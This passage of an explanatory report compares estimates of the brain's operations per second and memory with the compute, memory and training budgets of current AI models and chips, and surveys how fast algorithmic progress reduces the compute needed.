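Sharing weights also makes learning easier, because what the network learns at one position applies at all the others. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, measured this by training two versions of an image classifier on 1.3 million photographs. The version with shared weights labelled 63.5 percent of test pictures correctly, compared with 46.7 percent for the version with separate weights at each position.

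The team then proposed a way that a brain could get the same benefit, through a sleep-like phase in which connections between neighbouring neurons make groups of them respond alike, so that their weights drift towards the group's average. In the large experiments they skipped the simulated sleep and set the weights to the average directly. Averaging after every 256 pictures raised the score to 61.7 percent, and averaging a hundredth as often gave 54.5 percent. A brain might therefore learn almost as well as a convolutional network, but it would still need a synapse for every copy of every weight.

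Filters account for only part of the brain's memory. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18 percent of the cortex and says he has no equally clear example for most of the rest. Even if a machine needed no memory for what the visual cortex stores, it would still have to store the other 82 percent. A larger saving depends on his more speculative idea that the whole brain keeps many copies of the same knowledge.

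### Slow signals, noise and short wires

A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times per second, while a chip completes about a billion steps in that time. One fast circuit can therefore do the computations of many neurons one after another, which reduces the number of circuits a machine needs. The machine still has to store every weight and perform every multiplication, so it needs the same amount of memory and the same number of operations.

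A computer's speed reduces the number of operations only if it allows a different method. For example, a program can find a name in a sorted list of a million by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. This takes about 20 comparisons in a row, whereas a network that compares the name with every entry at once makes a million. Nobody knows how much of human thinking could be reorganised in this way. The search works only because the names are in order, and the features that distinguish one face from another may have no obvious order.

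Neurons are also unreliable, and the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that this is probably why the brain uses so many of them to represent one quantity. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 neurons makes the result ten times as precise. A computer gets the same improvement by adding three or four bits to one number.

Replacing groups of neurons with single numbers would save both memory and operations. If each of 100 neurons connects to each of 100 others, and each group represents one quantity, a program could replace 10,000 synapses with one weight and one multiplication. This is an extreme case, because real groups are less densely connected and probably represent more than one quantity. Carlsmith thought the saving might be large and would have investigated it first if he had more time. The evidence that a few variables can describe thousands of neurons is inconclusive,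 though, because an animal in an experiment may be using only a few of the patterns its brain can produce.

The brain's wiring is mostly local, because long fibres take up space and use energy. A neuron can only use information that reaches it through a fibre, while a program can fetch any number in memory by its address. A computer can therefore store one copy of a weight and use it for many connections. Sharing weights this way saves memory but not multiplications, and it adds the traffic between memory and processor that made Mahoney's 2009 supercomputer design so slow.

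### Copying a trained network

A person can't copy what another person's synapses have learned. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. By that estimate, 1,000 engineers need about 20,000 years of learning between them. A laboratory can instead train one network and copy it to 1,000 machines.

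Moravec calculated in 1988 that the human genome's roughly 10^10 bits are far too few to specify the brain's 10^14 synapses individually, so people have to form most of their connections through growth and experience. A new machine, by contrast, can start with every weight already in place.

Copying saves training compute, but it doesn't change either of Mahoney's estimates, because each of the 1,000 machines still has to store the whole network and perform all the operations itself.

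### Running only part of the network

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

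*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It performs roughly a tenth as many operations as a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for each token. But it needs just as much memory, because the next token may require any of the parameters.

Most of the brain's synapses are idle at any moment, which already saves it operations. Mixture-of-experts models make a similar saving on chips by switching whole blocks of numbers on and off, because chips work best on large blocks. Skipping idle synapses would lower Mahoney's estimate of operations per second but not his estimate of memory.

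The unused weights still improve the model. *The qs Inequality* (2026) reanalyses results from 2022, when researchers added 128 experts to a model and ran one at a time. The model used 1.3 billion parameters per token but predicted text about as well as a dense model 3.7 times that size would.

However, a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer. When the researchers added experts without increasing the number in use, the models kept getting better at predicting text and at answering trivia and common-sense questions, but they improved at school mathematics problems only at first and then got worse. Among models that predicted text equally well, those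 that performed more operations per token solved more of the mathematics problems. Neither further training by trial and error nor more computation when answering removed this difference.

This suggests that a machine can add knowledge mainly by adding memory, while reasoning also needs operations. But part of the decline may come from a shortage of data. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 125 billion tokens are enough for only about 6 billion parameters.

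Very small models show a similar need for data. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixture-of-experts models that used 10 million parameters per token did worse than dense ones after training on 200 million tokens, but better after 4 billion. A model that uses fewer operations when it runs can therefore need more training.

### Shorter numbers and smaller networks

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for weights to a quarter. The number of multiplications stays the same, but each one can use a much smaller circuit. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers takes about 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16.

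Rounding a model's weights introduces errors, and if the rounding is coarse enough, the model must lose information. John Morris and colleagues found that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model that had memorised that much could not keep all of it at two bits per parameter.

Storing weights at low precision does little to reduce Mahoney's memory estimate, because he already assumed only one bit per synapse. At four bits per weight, a brain-sized network would need 4 × 10^15 bits, four times his estimate.

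Distillation replaces the network with a smaller one. Engineers train a large model, the teacher, and then train a small model, the student, to reproduce its answers. They often use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer, which contain more information than its top answer alone. The student needs less memory and fewer operations, but it usually loses some of the teacher's ability and may do badly on questions unlike those in its training.

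Training a large model and then shrinking it tends to work better than training a small one from the start. In an update to his post, Byrnes suggests this is because a learner may need to track a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case the evidence eventually favours one. Engineers can remove most of these after training. If the brain works like this, many of its synapses may be there for learning, and a machine that only uses what it has learned could leave them out. But many jobs require continued learning, and a machine doing those jobs would need some of that extra capacity.

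The table applies these methods to the 30-billion-parameter model. It counts one multiplication for each weight in use.

| Version | Memory for weights | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit weights | 60 gigabytes | 3 × 10^10 |
| Mixture of experts, 16-bit weights | 60 gigabytes | 3 × 10^9 |
| Mixture of experts, 4-bit weights | 15 gigabytes | 3 × 10^9, on shorter numbers |
| Dense student with 3 billion parameters, 16-bit weights | 6 gigabytes | 3 × 10^9 |

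These versions would not be equally good. The student uses the least memory partly because it has the least room for knowledge.

### Which brain functions could a machine leave out?

In late 2007, Mahoney argued on the mailing list that a machine should model the human brain as a million blocks of 10^5 neurons each. Another member, Dennis Gorelik, replied that even a mouse's brain does far more than an AI needs to. A mouse has to recognise images and sounds, control its muscles quickly and survive in a stressful environment, and Gorelik thought these abilities took up most of its brain.

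Mahoney had also said that researchers had spent decades looking for an alternative to neural networks that needed less computing power, without success. Gorelik answered that this showed only that they lacked the right algorithms, not that the hardware was too weak. He added that the brain uses different algorithms for vision, speech and movement, so AI didn't need one method for everything. Mahoney replied that neural networks, unlike most other algorithms, were useful for all of these problems.

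Gorelik was right that a failed search doesn't prove that human-level AI needs more hardware. But Mahoney's reply gives a reason not to count on a shortcut that works for only one task. Even a very efficient chess program can be no help with most paid work.

The cerebellum is the most obvious part to leave out, since it helps control movement. It contains about 69 billion neurons, which is around 80 percent of the brain's total according to Carlsmith and half according to Byrnes. Byrnes thinks the whole structure exists to make up for slow nerve signals, so a machine would not need it.

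The cerebellum holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, but leaving it out would save less than 80 percent of the computation. Most of its neurons are tiny cells with few synapses, and it makes up only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 percent of its energy. Mahoney's estimate greatly overstates the cerebellum's share because it counts about 8,000 synapses for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. At the same 8,000 synapses each, the 16 billion neurons in the cortex have only 1.3 × 10^14 synapses, but most of the apparent saving from leaving out the cerebellum comes from correcting that overcount.

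A few people are born without a cerebellum. Some researchers report that these people's intelligence is barely affected, but others dispute this, and some of these people have severe impairments. Carlsmith also cites Pulsifer and colleagues (2004), who studied 71 patients after surgery that removes or disconnects half of the cerebrum to stop severe seizures. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients with scores to compare. But that half was already diseased, so the study doesn't show that people could manage with half of a healthy brain.

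Carlsmith doubts that leaving out parts of the brain would reduce the computation tenfold, but his estimate also covers tasks such as surgery and calligraphy. A machine that does only intellectual work could leave out more, though Byrnes expects that dropping irrelevant functions such as smell would cut the computation by only about half.

### Where chips do extra work

Some of these savings disappear if a machine copies the brain's wiring. Gorelik and Mahoney also disagreed about how to store that wiring. In the simulation Mahoney cited, nearly any two neurons in a block of 10^5 were close enough to connect, but only about 10 percent of the possible connections existed. Mahoney proposed a full table with 10^10 cells. Gorelik called this poor design and preferred listing only the actual connections, using 17 bits to identify each target neuron and 4 bits for the weight.

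Gorelik calculated that the list would take 8.5 gigabytes, but he multiplied the 17 bits by 4 when he should have added them. The correct figure is:

**10^5 neurons × 10,000 connections × (17 + 4) bits = 2.1 × 10^10 bits, or about 2.6 gigabytes**

A full table with 4 bits per cell takes 5 gigabytes, which agrees with Mahoney's reply that it would need only twice as much space as a list of connections. With one-bit weights, the table is smaller than the list (1.25 gigabytes versus 2.25), because most of the list's space is used to record where the connections go.

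The list needs only 10^9 multiplications per update. The table needs 10^10, and nine tenths of those are for connections that don't exist. Mahoney still preferred the table because it avoids slow jumps around memory and lets a processor handle many cells with one instruction.

Present-day networks have the same problem. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that setting weights to zero does not shrink a dense multiplication. The chip still multiplies by the zeros unless engineers remove whole rows, columns or experts, whereas a missing connection in the brain needs no operations.

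Brain tissue may also do some calculations more efficiently than a digital chip can. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's example of adding two numbers with electric currents. Currents that flow into the same wire add up by themselves, whereas a digital chip needs a circuit of many transistors to add numbers. A program that reproduced every such process in a neuron could need far more operations than the neuron seems to perform.

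Imitating hardware part by part takes a lot of computation even when the original is simple. Programmers once simulated every transistor of the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran at about a million cycles per second. On a computer with a clock a thousand times faster, the simulation ran at only about a thousand cycles per second, a millionth of the computer's own clock rate. A program that does the 6502's arithmetic directly avoids most of this slowdown, but its author has to know what the chip is calculating, and nobody yet knows what most of the brain is calculating.

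## How do present computers and AI models compare with the two numbers?

A single leading AI chip of late 2026 can perform more than 10^16 operations per second, but holding 10^15 bits in fast memory takes more than 400 of these chips. Present AI models need much less speed and memory than Mahoney estimates for the brain. The best model whose size has been published uses about a thousandth of the operations per second and about a forty-fifth of the memory in his estimates.

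### How many chips it takes

Nvidia's newest AI chip is the Rubin, which the company builds into racks of 72. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory beside the processor. Nvidia gives the chip's top speed as 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s when the program uses 16 bits for each number, 1.75 × 10^16 with 8 bits and 3.5 × 10^16 with 4 bits. It also advertises 5 × 10^16 with 4 bits, but that figure applies only to networks with many zero weights, which the chip can skip.

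Mahoney's 10^15 bits are 125 terabytes, so reading them all ten times per second means reading 1,250 terabytes per second. The table shows each requirement divided by what one Rubin chip supplies, rounded up.

| Requirement | One Rubin chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 operations per second, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 3 |
| 10^16 operations per second, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1 |
| Reading 1,250 terabytes per second | 19.2 terabytes per second | 66 |
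| Holding 125 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes | 435 |

The memory requirement is now much harder to meet than the speed requirement. The 435 chips would fill just over six racks, and with 8-bit numbers they could perform 7.6 × 10^18 operations per second, 760 times Mahoney's figure. They would use about 1.1 megawatts, based on Nvidia's figures for a large data centre.

Real programs run below these top speeds. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's models use about 40 percent of what their chips can deliver. At that rate, 10^16 operations per second would take two Rubin chips instead of one.

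Each rack also has up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to its ordinary processors, so two racks could hold all 125 terabytes using both kinds of memory. But about 84 terabytes would be in the slower memory, and reading them through the links to the AI chips would take at least 0.6 seconds, compared with the tenth of a second in Mahoney's estimate.

Assuming one bit per synapse also makes the comparison too favourable to computers. If each of the 10^15 synapses became an 8-bit weight, the network would take up 1,000 terabytes and need about 3,500 chips. Mahoney's 2009 design, which stores full tables of connections, would need about 4,300 chips for its memory and between 6 and 58 for its arithmetic. Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin chips. They have enough memory for about 90 networks of 10^15 bits and enough arithmetic capacity for 70,000.

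Raw speed is therefore a poor guide to how well a chip runs a large network. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that how fast chips run AI models can improve much more than their FLOP/s. Mahoney's two numbers would not show that kind of improvement.

### Models of known size

When a language model runs, it uses each active parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the research group Epoch AI counts this pair as two operations, to match how makers rate their chips. A model's speed requirement is therefore:

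**operations per second = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second**

Most companies keep the sizes of their best models secret, but the developers of open-weight models publish theirs and let anyone download the parameters. The strongest at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. At 50 tokens per second, it needs:

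**2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 50 = 1.04 × 10^13 operations per second**

Fifty tokens per second is about 15 times as fast as people talk. Boaz Barak puts ordinary speech at about 200 tokens per minute in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022).

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 8-bit precision, at which the parameters take up 2.24 × 10^13 bits of memory, or 2.8 terabytes. They would fit on ten Rubin chips. The parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

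The table adds the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. It also includes Nesov's guess of 450 billion active parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. All the speeds are calculated at 50 tokens per second, and the memory at 8 bits per parameter.

| Model | Operations per second | Mahoney's 10^16 is larger by | Bits | Mahoney's 10^15 is larger by |
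|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 5.5 × 10^12 | 1,800 times | 8.8 × 10^12 | 110 times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.0 × 10^13 | 960 times | 2.2 × 10^13 | 45 times |
| Claude Opus 4 series (a guess) | 4.5 × 10^13 | 220 times | unknown | unknown |

The gap in memory looks smaller partly because Mahoney counted each synapse as only one bit. If each synapse and each parameter is counted as one stored number, the brain has about 360 times as many as Kimi.

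Much of Kimi's memory also holds facts beyond what any one person knows. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi can store between 5 × 10^12 and 10^13 bits of facts, compared with Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for a person. A model that stored only one worker's knowledge might therefore need much less memory, though nobody has shown how to remove the extra facts without harming the model's reasoning.

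### How close these models are to the best

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the open models Kimi and Ergo were 93 and 177 days behind, respectively. Kimi scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI used a different index and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026.

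Kimi does less well in a ranking based on use. Agent Arena evaluates models using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands from more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave the models long tasks. 问舟 reports that Kimi came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

Even so, a model of undisclosed size would need 100 trillion active parameters, almost a thousand times as many as Kimi, to use Mahoney's estimate of 10^16 operations per second at 50 tokens per second. The memory gap could be much smaller. Nvidia uses a model with 10 trillion parameters as an example when it compares its racks. At 8 bits per parameter, a model of that size would take up 8 × 10^13 bits, about a twelfth of Mahoney's memory estimate.

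The rule of two operations per parameter may also underestimate the computation some closed models need. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". A looped model passes each token through some layers more than once, so it performs more operations without more parameters. If Astra used every layer twice, it would need four operations per active parameter.

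### Was Mahoney right about language?

Mahoney guessed that language alone would need at least 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) and about 10^13 operations per second. His experience with text compression suggested that a good model of a gigabyte of text needs far more than a few gigabytes of memory.

Kimi's 1.04 × 10^13 operations per second match the guess almost exactly, but only at the chosen speed of 50 tokens per second. At the speed people talk, Kimi needs about 7 × 10^11 operations per second, so the match doesn't confirm the guess. Its memory is 22 times Mahoney's minimum, but that doesn't confirm the minimum either, since Kimi also interprets images and writes software.

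Smaller models are a better test. The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the previous section takes up 4.8 × 10^11 bits with 16-bit weights and 1.2 × 10^11 with 4-bit weights. With 3 billion active parameters, it needs 3 × 10^11 operations per second to produce 50 tokens per second. Models of this size write fluent text and answer questions on most subjects. If that is good enough, Mahoney's minimum for memory was two to eight times too high and his figure for speed about 30 times.

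Bigger models still predict text better, so no particular size marks the point at which a machine has "modelled" language. Developers continue to measure progress much as Mahoney's benchmark did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a record of how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and describes this as a measure of how well they compress text.

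Kaplan adds that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. That stage can raise a model's ability without making it bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more of this training. On the company's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Mahoney's guess covered only language modelling, but much of what makes present systems useful comes from other training.

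### What they can do

In 2022, Barak guessed that an AI system would need between 10 and 100 trillion parameters to be as productive as people in many remote jobs. Kimi has fewer than 3 trillion and already does some of this work. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, compared with 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In a test at Moonshot, Kimi built a simulation of a walking human body with 402 muscle components, then improved its controller by running experiments and diagnosing the failures. The simulated person fell over within seconds at first, but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds.

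GPT-6 Astra is stronger in other areas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, it completed 72.6 percent of tasks, taking about 40 minutes on each. Latent.Space, a publication for AI engineers, used it for more than 20 billion tokens of practical work and judged it a capable AI engineer, at less than $6 an hour.

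These systems therefore do a large part of the intellectual work that people are paid for, and some of it better than nearly anyone. They are also unreliable at some tasks. Astra, for example, fails more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks. For the work that Kimi does well, a machine clearly needs far less than 10^16 operations per second and 10^15 bits, but we can't infer from Kimi's record how much computing the remaining work would take.

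### Longer thinking and larger teams

Models now solve hard problems by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Nvidia says agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as older AI applications. Writing a single chain requires no more operations per second than writing ordinary text, but it takes longer. If the model has to finish as quickly as a person would, it must produce tokens faster.

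Barak estimated the speed at 10^5 to 10^6 tokens per hour, allowing for unspoken thoughts and for generating 10 to 100 attempts and keeping the best. At that rate, a model with Kimi's active parameters would need between 6 × 10^12 and 6 × 10^13 operations per second, still at least 170 times below Mahoney's figure.

Token counts for present models also suggest that long reasoning doesn't close the gap. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that the model produced 42 million tokens while answering nine sets of test questions. Generating that many would take Kimi about 9 × 10^18 operations, which a machine running at Mahoney's 10^16 operations per second could perform in 15 minutes. No person could answer nine sets of difficult questions that quickly. But the calculation leaves out the operations needed to read the questions, and Astra may use many more operations per token than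 Kimi.

The figure of two operations per active parameter also leaves out most of the computation needed for a long context, the text that a model can refer to while it works. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Moonshot replaced some of Kimi's layers with ones that make fewer comparisons, but the figure is still too low for very long tasks.

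Running many agents at once multiplies the operations per second. About 960 copies of Kimi, each producing 50 tokens per second, would use 10^16 operations per second. If a system needs a thousand agents to do one person's work, most of its apparent advantage over the brain estimate disappears. Latent.Space found that Astra can direct other agents, and companies seldom publish how many agents worked on an impressive result. A team of agents that does the work of several people should be compared with several brains.

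Extra agents add much less to the memory needed, because they can share one copy of the parameters. Ten Rubin chips could hold Kimi and, at top speed, do the arithmetic for about 17,000 conversations. In practice they would support fewer, since each conversation also needs memory for its own context. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that, by an upper estimate, nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

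### Learning at work and physical skill

A person keeps learning at work, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. After that, the model can use new information only if it is in its context or in notes it can look up. Barak wrote that an employer does not want to simulate an employee's first day over and over.

Context windows have grown from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3, or about three pages, to about a million tokens in Astra and Kimi, which Artificial Analysis puts at roughly 1,500 pages. The diary of Claude Fredericks, Barak's example of a very full record of a life, is more than 40 times longer than that, at about 65,000 pages.

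A machine that adjusted its parameters while it worked would need more operations per token and extra memory to compute the changes. Present models do not adjust theirs while working, so their figures may be too low for jobs that require a lot of continued learning.

Barak also worried that small errors would build up. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. This problem has become much less serious. Latent.Space reports that Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread.

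The comparison is also uneven because Mahoney's figures include the parts of the brain that control the body, while Kimi only takes in text and images and produces text. But even if leaving those parts out cut the computation tenfold, which Carlsmith doubted, the remaining 10^15 operations per second would be about 100 times what Kimi uses.

### Thirty years of learning and one training run

A person learns for years before becoming good at skilled work. A brain that performs 10^16 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years, performs:

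**10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25 operations**

Cotra used a total of this kind in her forecasts and called it the lifetime anchor. One rack of 72 Rubin chips, running at top speed with 8-bit numbers, would perform that many operations in about three months, and Nvidia's 100-megawatt data centre would take about four hours.

The largest training runs have already passed this total. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or 94 times the lifetime figure. Another model may have used more, because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate. Since 2010, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold per year.

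Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain, by a factor of 3 in either direction for the most confident and 31 for the most speculative. Even if Astra's true total were 31 times lower than estimated, it would be 3 × 10^25, still above the lifetime figure.

Some of Astra's competitors used much less computation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and in many cases far less. Nesov points out that this doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. But it does mean that some very capable systems were trained with an amount of computation within a factor of ten of that in a human lifetime.

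These totals don't all count the same kind of operation. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and each of Mahoney's operations involved only one bit. The database also counts only the training of the model itself, not the experiments a company runs beforehand to decide how to train it.

Models also learn from far more text than people do. The gigabyte of language a person encounters in a lifetime is roughly 250 million tokens, at four characters each. The 10-trillion-parameter model in Nvidia's example learns from 100 trillion tokens, 400,000 times as many. If a brain performs 10^25 operations while learning from 250 million tokens, it uses 4 × 10^16 operations per token. A model that used Astra's total operations to learn from 100 trillion tokens would use about 10^13 per token, several thousand times fewer.

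That comparison understates how much data a person learns from, because the brain also learns from what it sees, hears and touches. The senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, or 10^18 bits over 30 years, while 100 trillion tokens of plain text take up only about 3 × 10^15 bits. Most of the sensory data is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it helps people to reason or do skilled work. It may help enough to explain why people need so little text. Otherwise, the brain has a much better way of learning from text than present models do.

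A baby also has a head start because evolution shaped the brain's layout and its methods of learning. The lifetime total excludes the computation this would have taken. The genome can specify what kinds of cells to grow, roughly where to connect them and how their connections should change with experience. A new network usually starts with random weights, and engineers have to choose its layout and learning method.

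## How far have better algorithms cut the computing needed, and do they depend on hardware?

By most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls several-fold each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. Much of it seems to appear only in very large models, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more powerful hardware.

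### How researchers measure the gain

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers pick a level of performance and track how much computation it takes to train a system that reaches it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won a major contest in 2012. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 engineers could reach that accuracy with 1/44 of the computation. The computation needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 per year over seven years (44^(1/7)).

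Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to the data and found that the computation needed for the same performance halved about every eight months. To turn this halving time into a yearly factor:

**12 months ÷ 8 months = 1.5 halvings per year**

**2^1.5 = 2.8 times less computation per year**

One estimate of the total gain from better algorithms is about 22,000-fold. Computer chips improved much more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, gives only a 32-fold gain in ten years.

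Researchers often multiply training compute by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and call the result effective compute. For example, if a developer uses 4.3 times as much compute as the year before, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, effective compute grows about twelvefold. This multiplication assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

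### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale of ability. Its main method shows the computing needed for a given ability falling sixfold per year. Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and guessed that the true figure is about tenfold when all stages of training are counted, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

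The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several levels of ability, it tracks the model that reached that level with the least computation, then averages the results using weights chosen by judgement. On this average, the computation needed falls 60-fold per year, halving every two months. The median across the levels is much lower, at 16-fold per year.

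At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of only 1.6 per year when the training data and model size stay fixed.

These differences grow quickly over time:

| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, at fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 4 times |
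| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language models | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 220 times |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| MIRI | 60 times | 220,000 times |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could restrain AI, gives the published range as 3 to 60. It warns that governments could probably no longer control dangerous AI by restricting computing power if one consumer graphics card were enough to train it.

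The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, and because models soon reach the top scores on any one test. Researchers often have only a few models at each level of ability, so comparing a single pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the training compute. If progress continued at that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million (5^12) in a year.

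The statistical methods have other weaknesses. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, but some have better methods and data than others. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Ho called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

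Ho still thinks the computing needed is likely to fall several-fold per year, because different methods and individual cases support this. One case is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies a two- to fivefold fall per year.

### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run?

Those estimates all concern training, whereas Mahoney estimated run-time compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models by the price of completing benchmark tests with them. The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about five to ten per year. Part of this fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. To remove those effects, the study looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain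 of about three times per year.

A threefold fall per year means halving every seven and a half months, close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues found for training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares these two figures with a guess by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold per year, or halving every six months. The first figure is for running models, the second is for training them, and the third is a guess, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

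Reducing the computation needed to train a model can increase the computation needed to run it, and vice versa. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more computation in training but less when the model runs. Teaching models to reason before they answer has the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth as much as ten times more computation in the first stage of training, but these models write far more tokens, so each answer takes much more computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning as an improvement as big as the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, at least on some tests.

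### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach's team at MIT tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced one part at a time with an older version. Among other things, they changed the rule each unit applies to its total input, the way the network represents word order, and the method of adjusting the weights. They measured how much more computation the network needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

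The changes also saved less computing together than their separate savings would suggest. The team started from the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate savings from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gives a factor of 21.7, but the team measured only 7.9 when they made all the changes at once.

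They had not tested mixture-of-experts models, better training data or better ways of splitting text into tokens. Other researchers estimate that these cut the computing needed by factors of about 2, 3 and 1.6. Including them brings the total to 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is almost 300 times less than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

The team's next experiment suggested where most of the missing gain came from. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and recorded how prediction error fell as training compute increased. The results closely fit this formula:

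**prediction error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)**

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each design. The exponent α measures how quickly more compute reduces the rest of the error, and was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Because the Transformer's exponent is higher, its advantage grows with scale. If an LSTM uses C operations, the amount that a Transformer saves is proportional to:

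**C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28**

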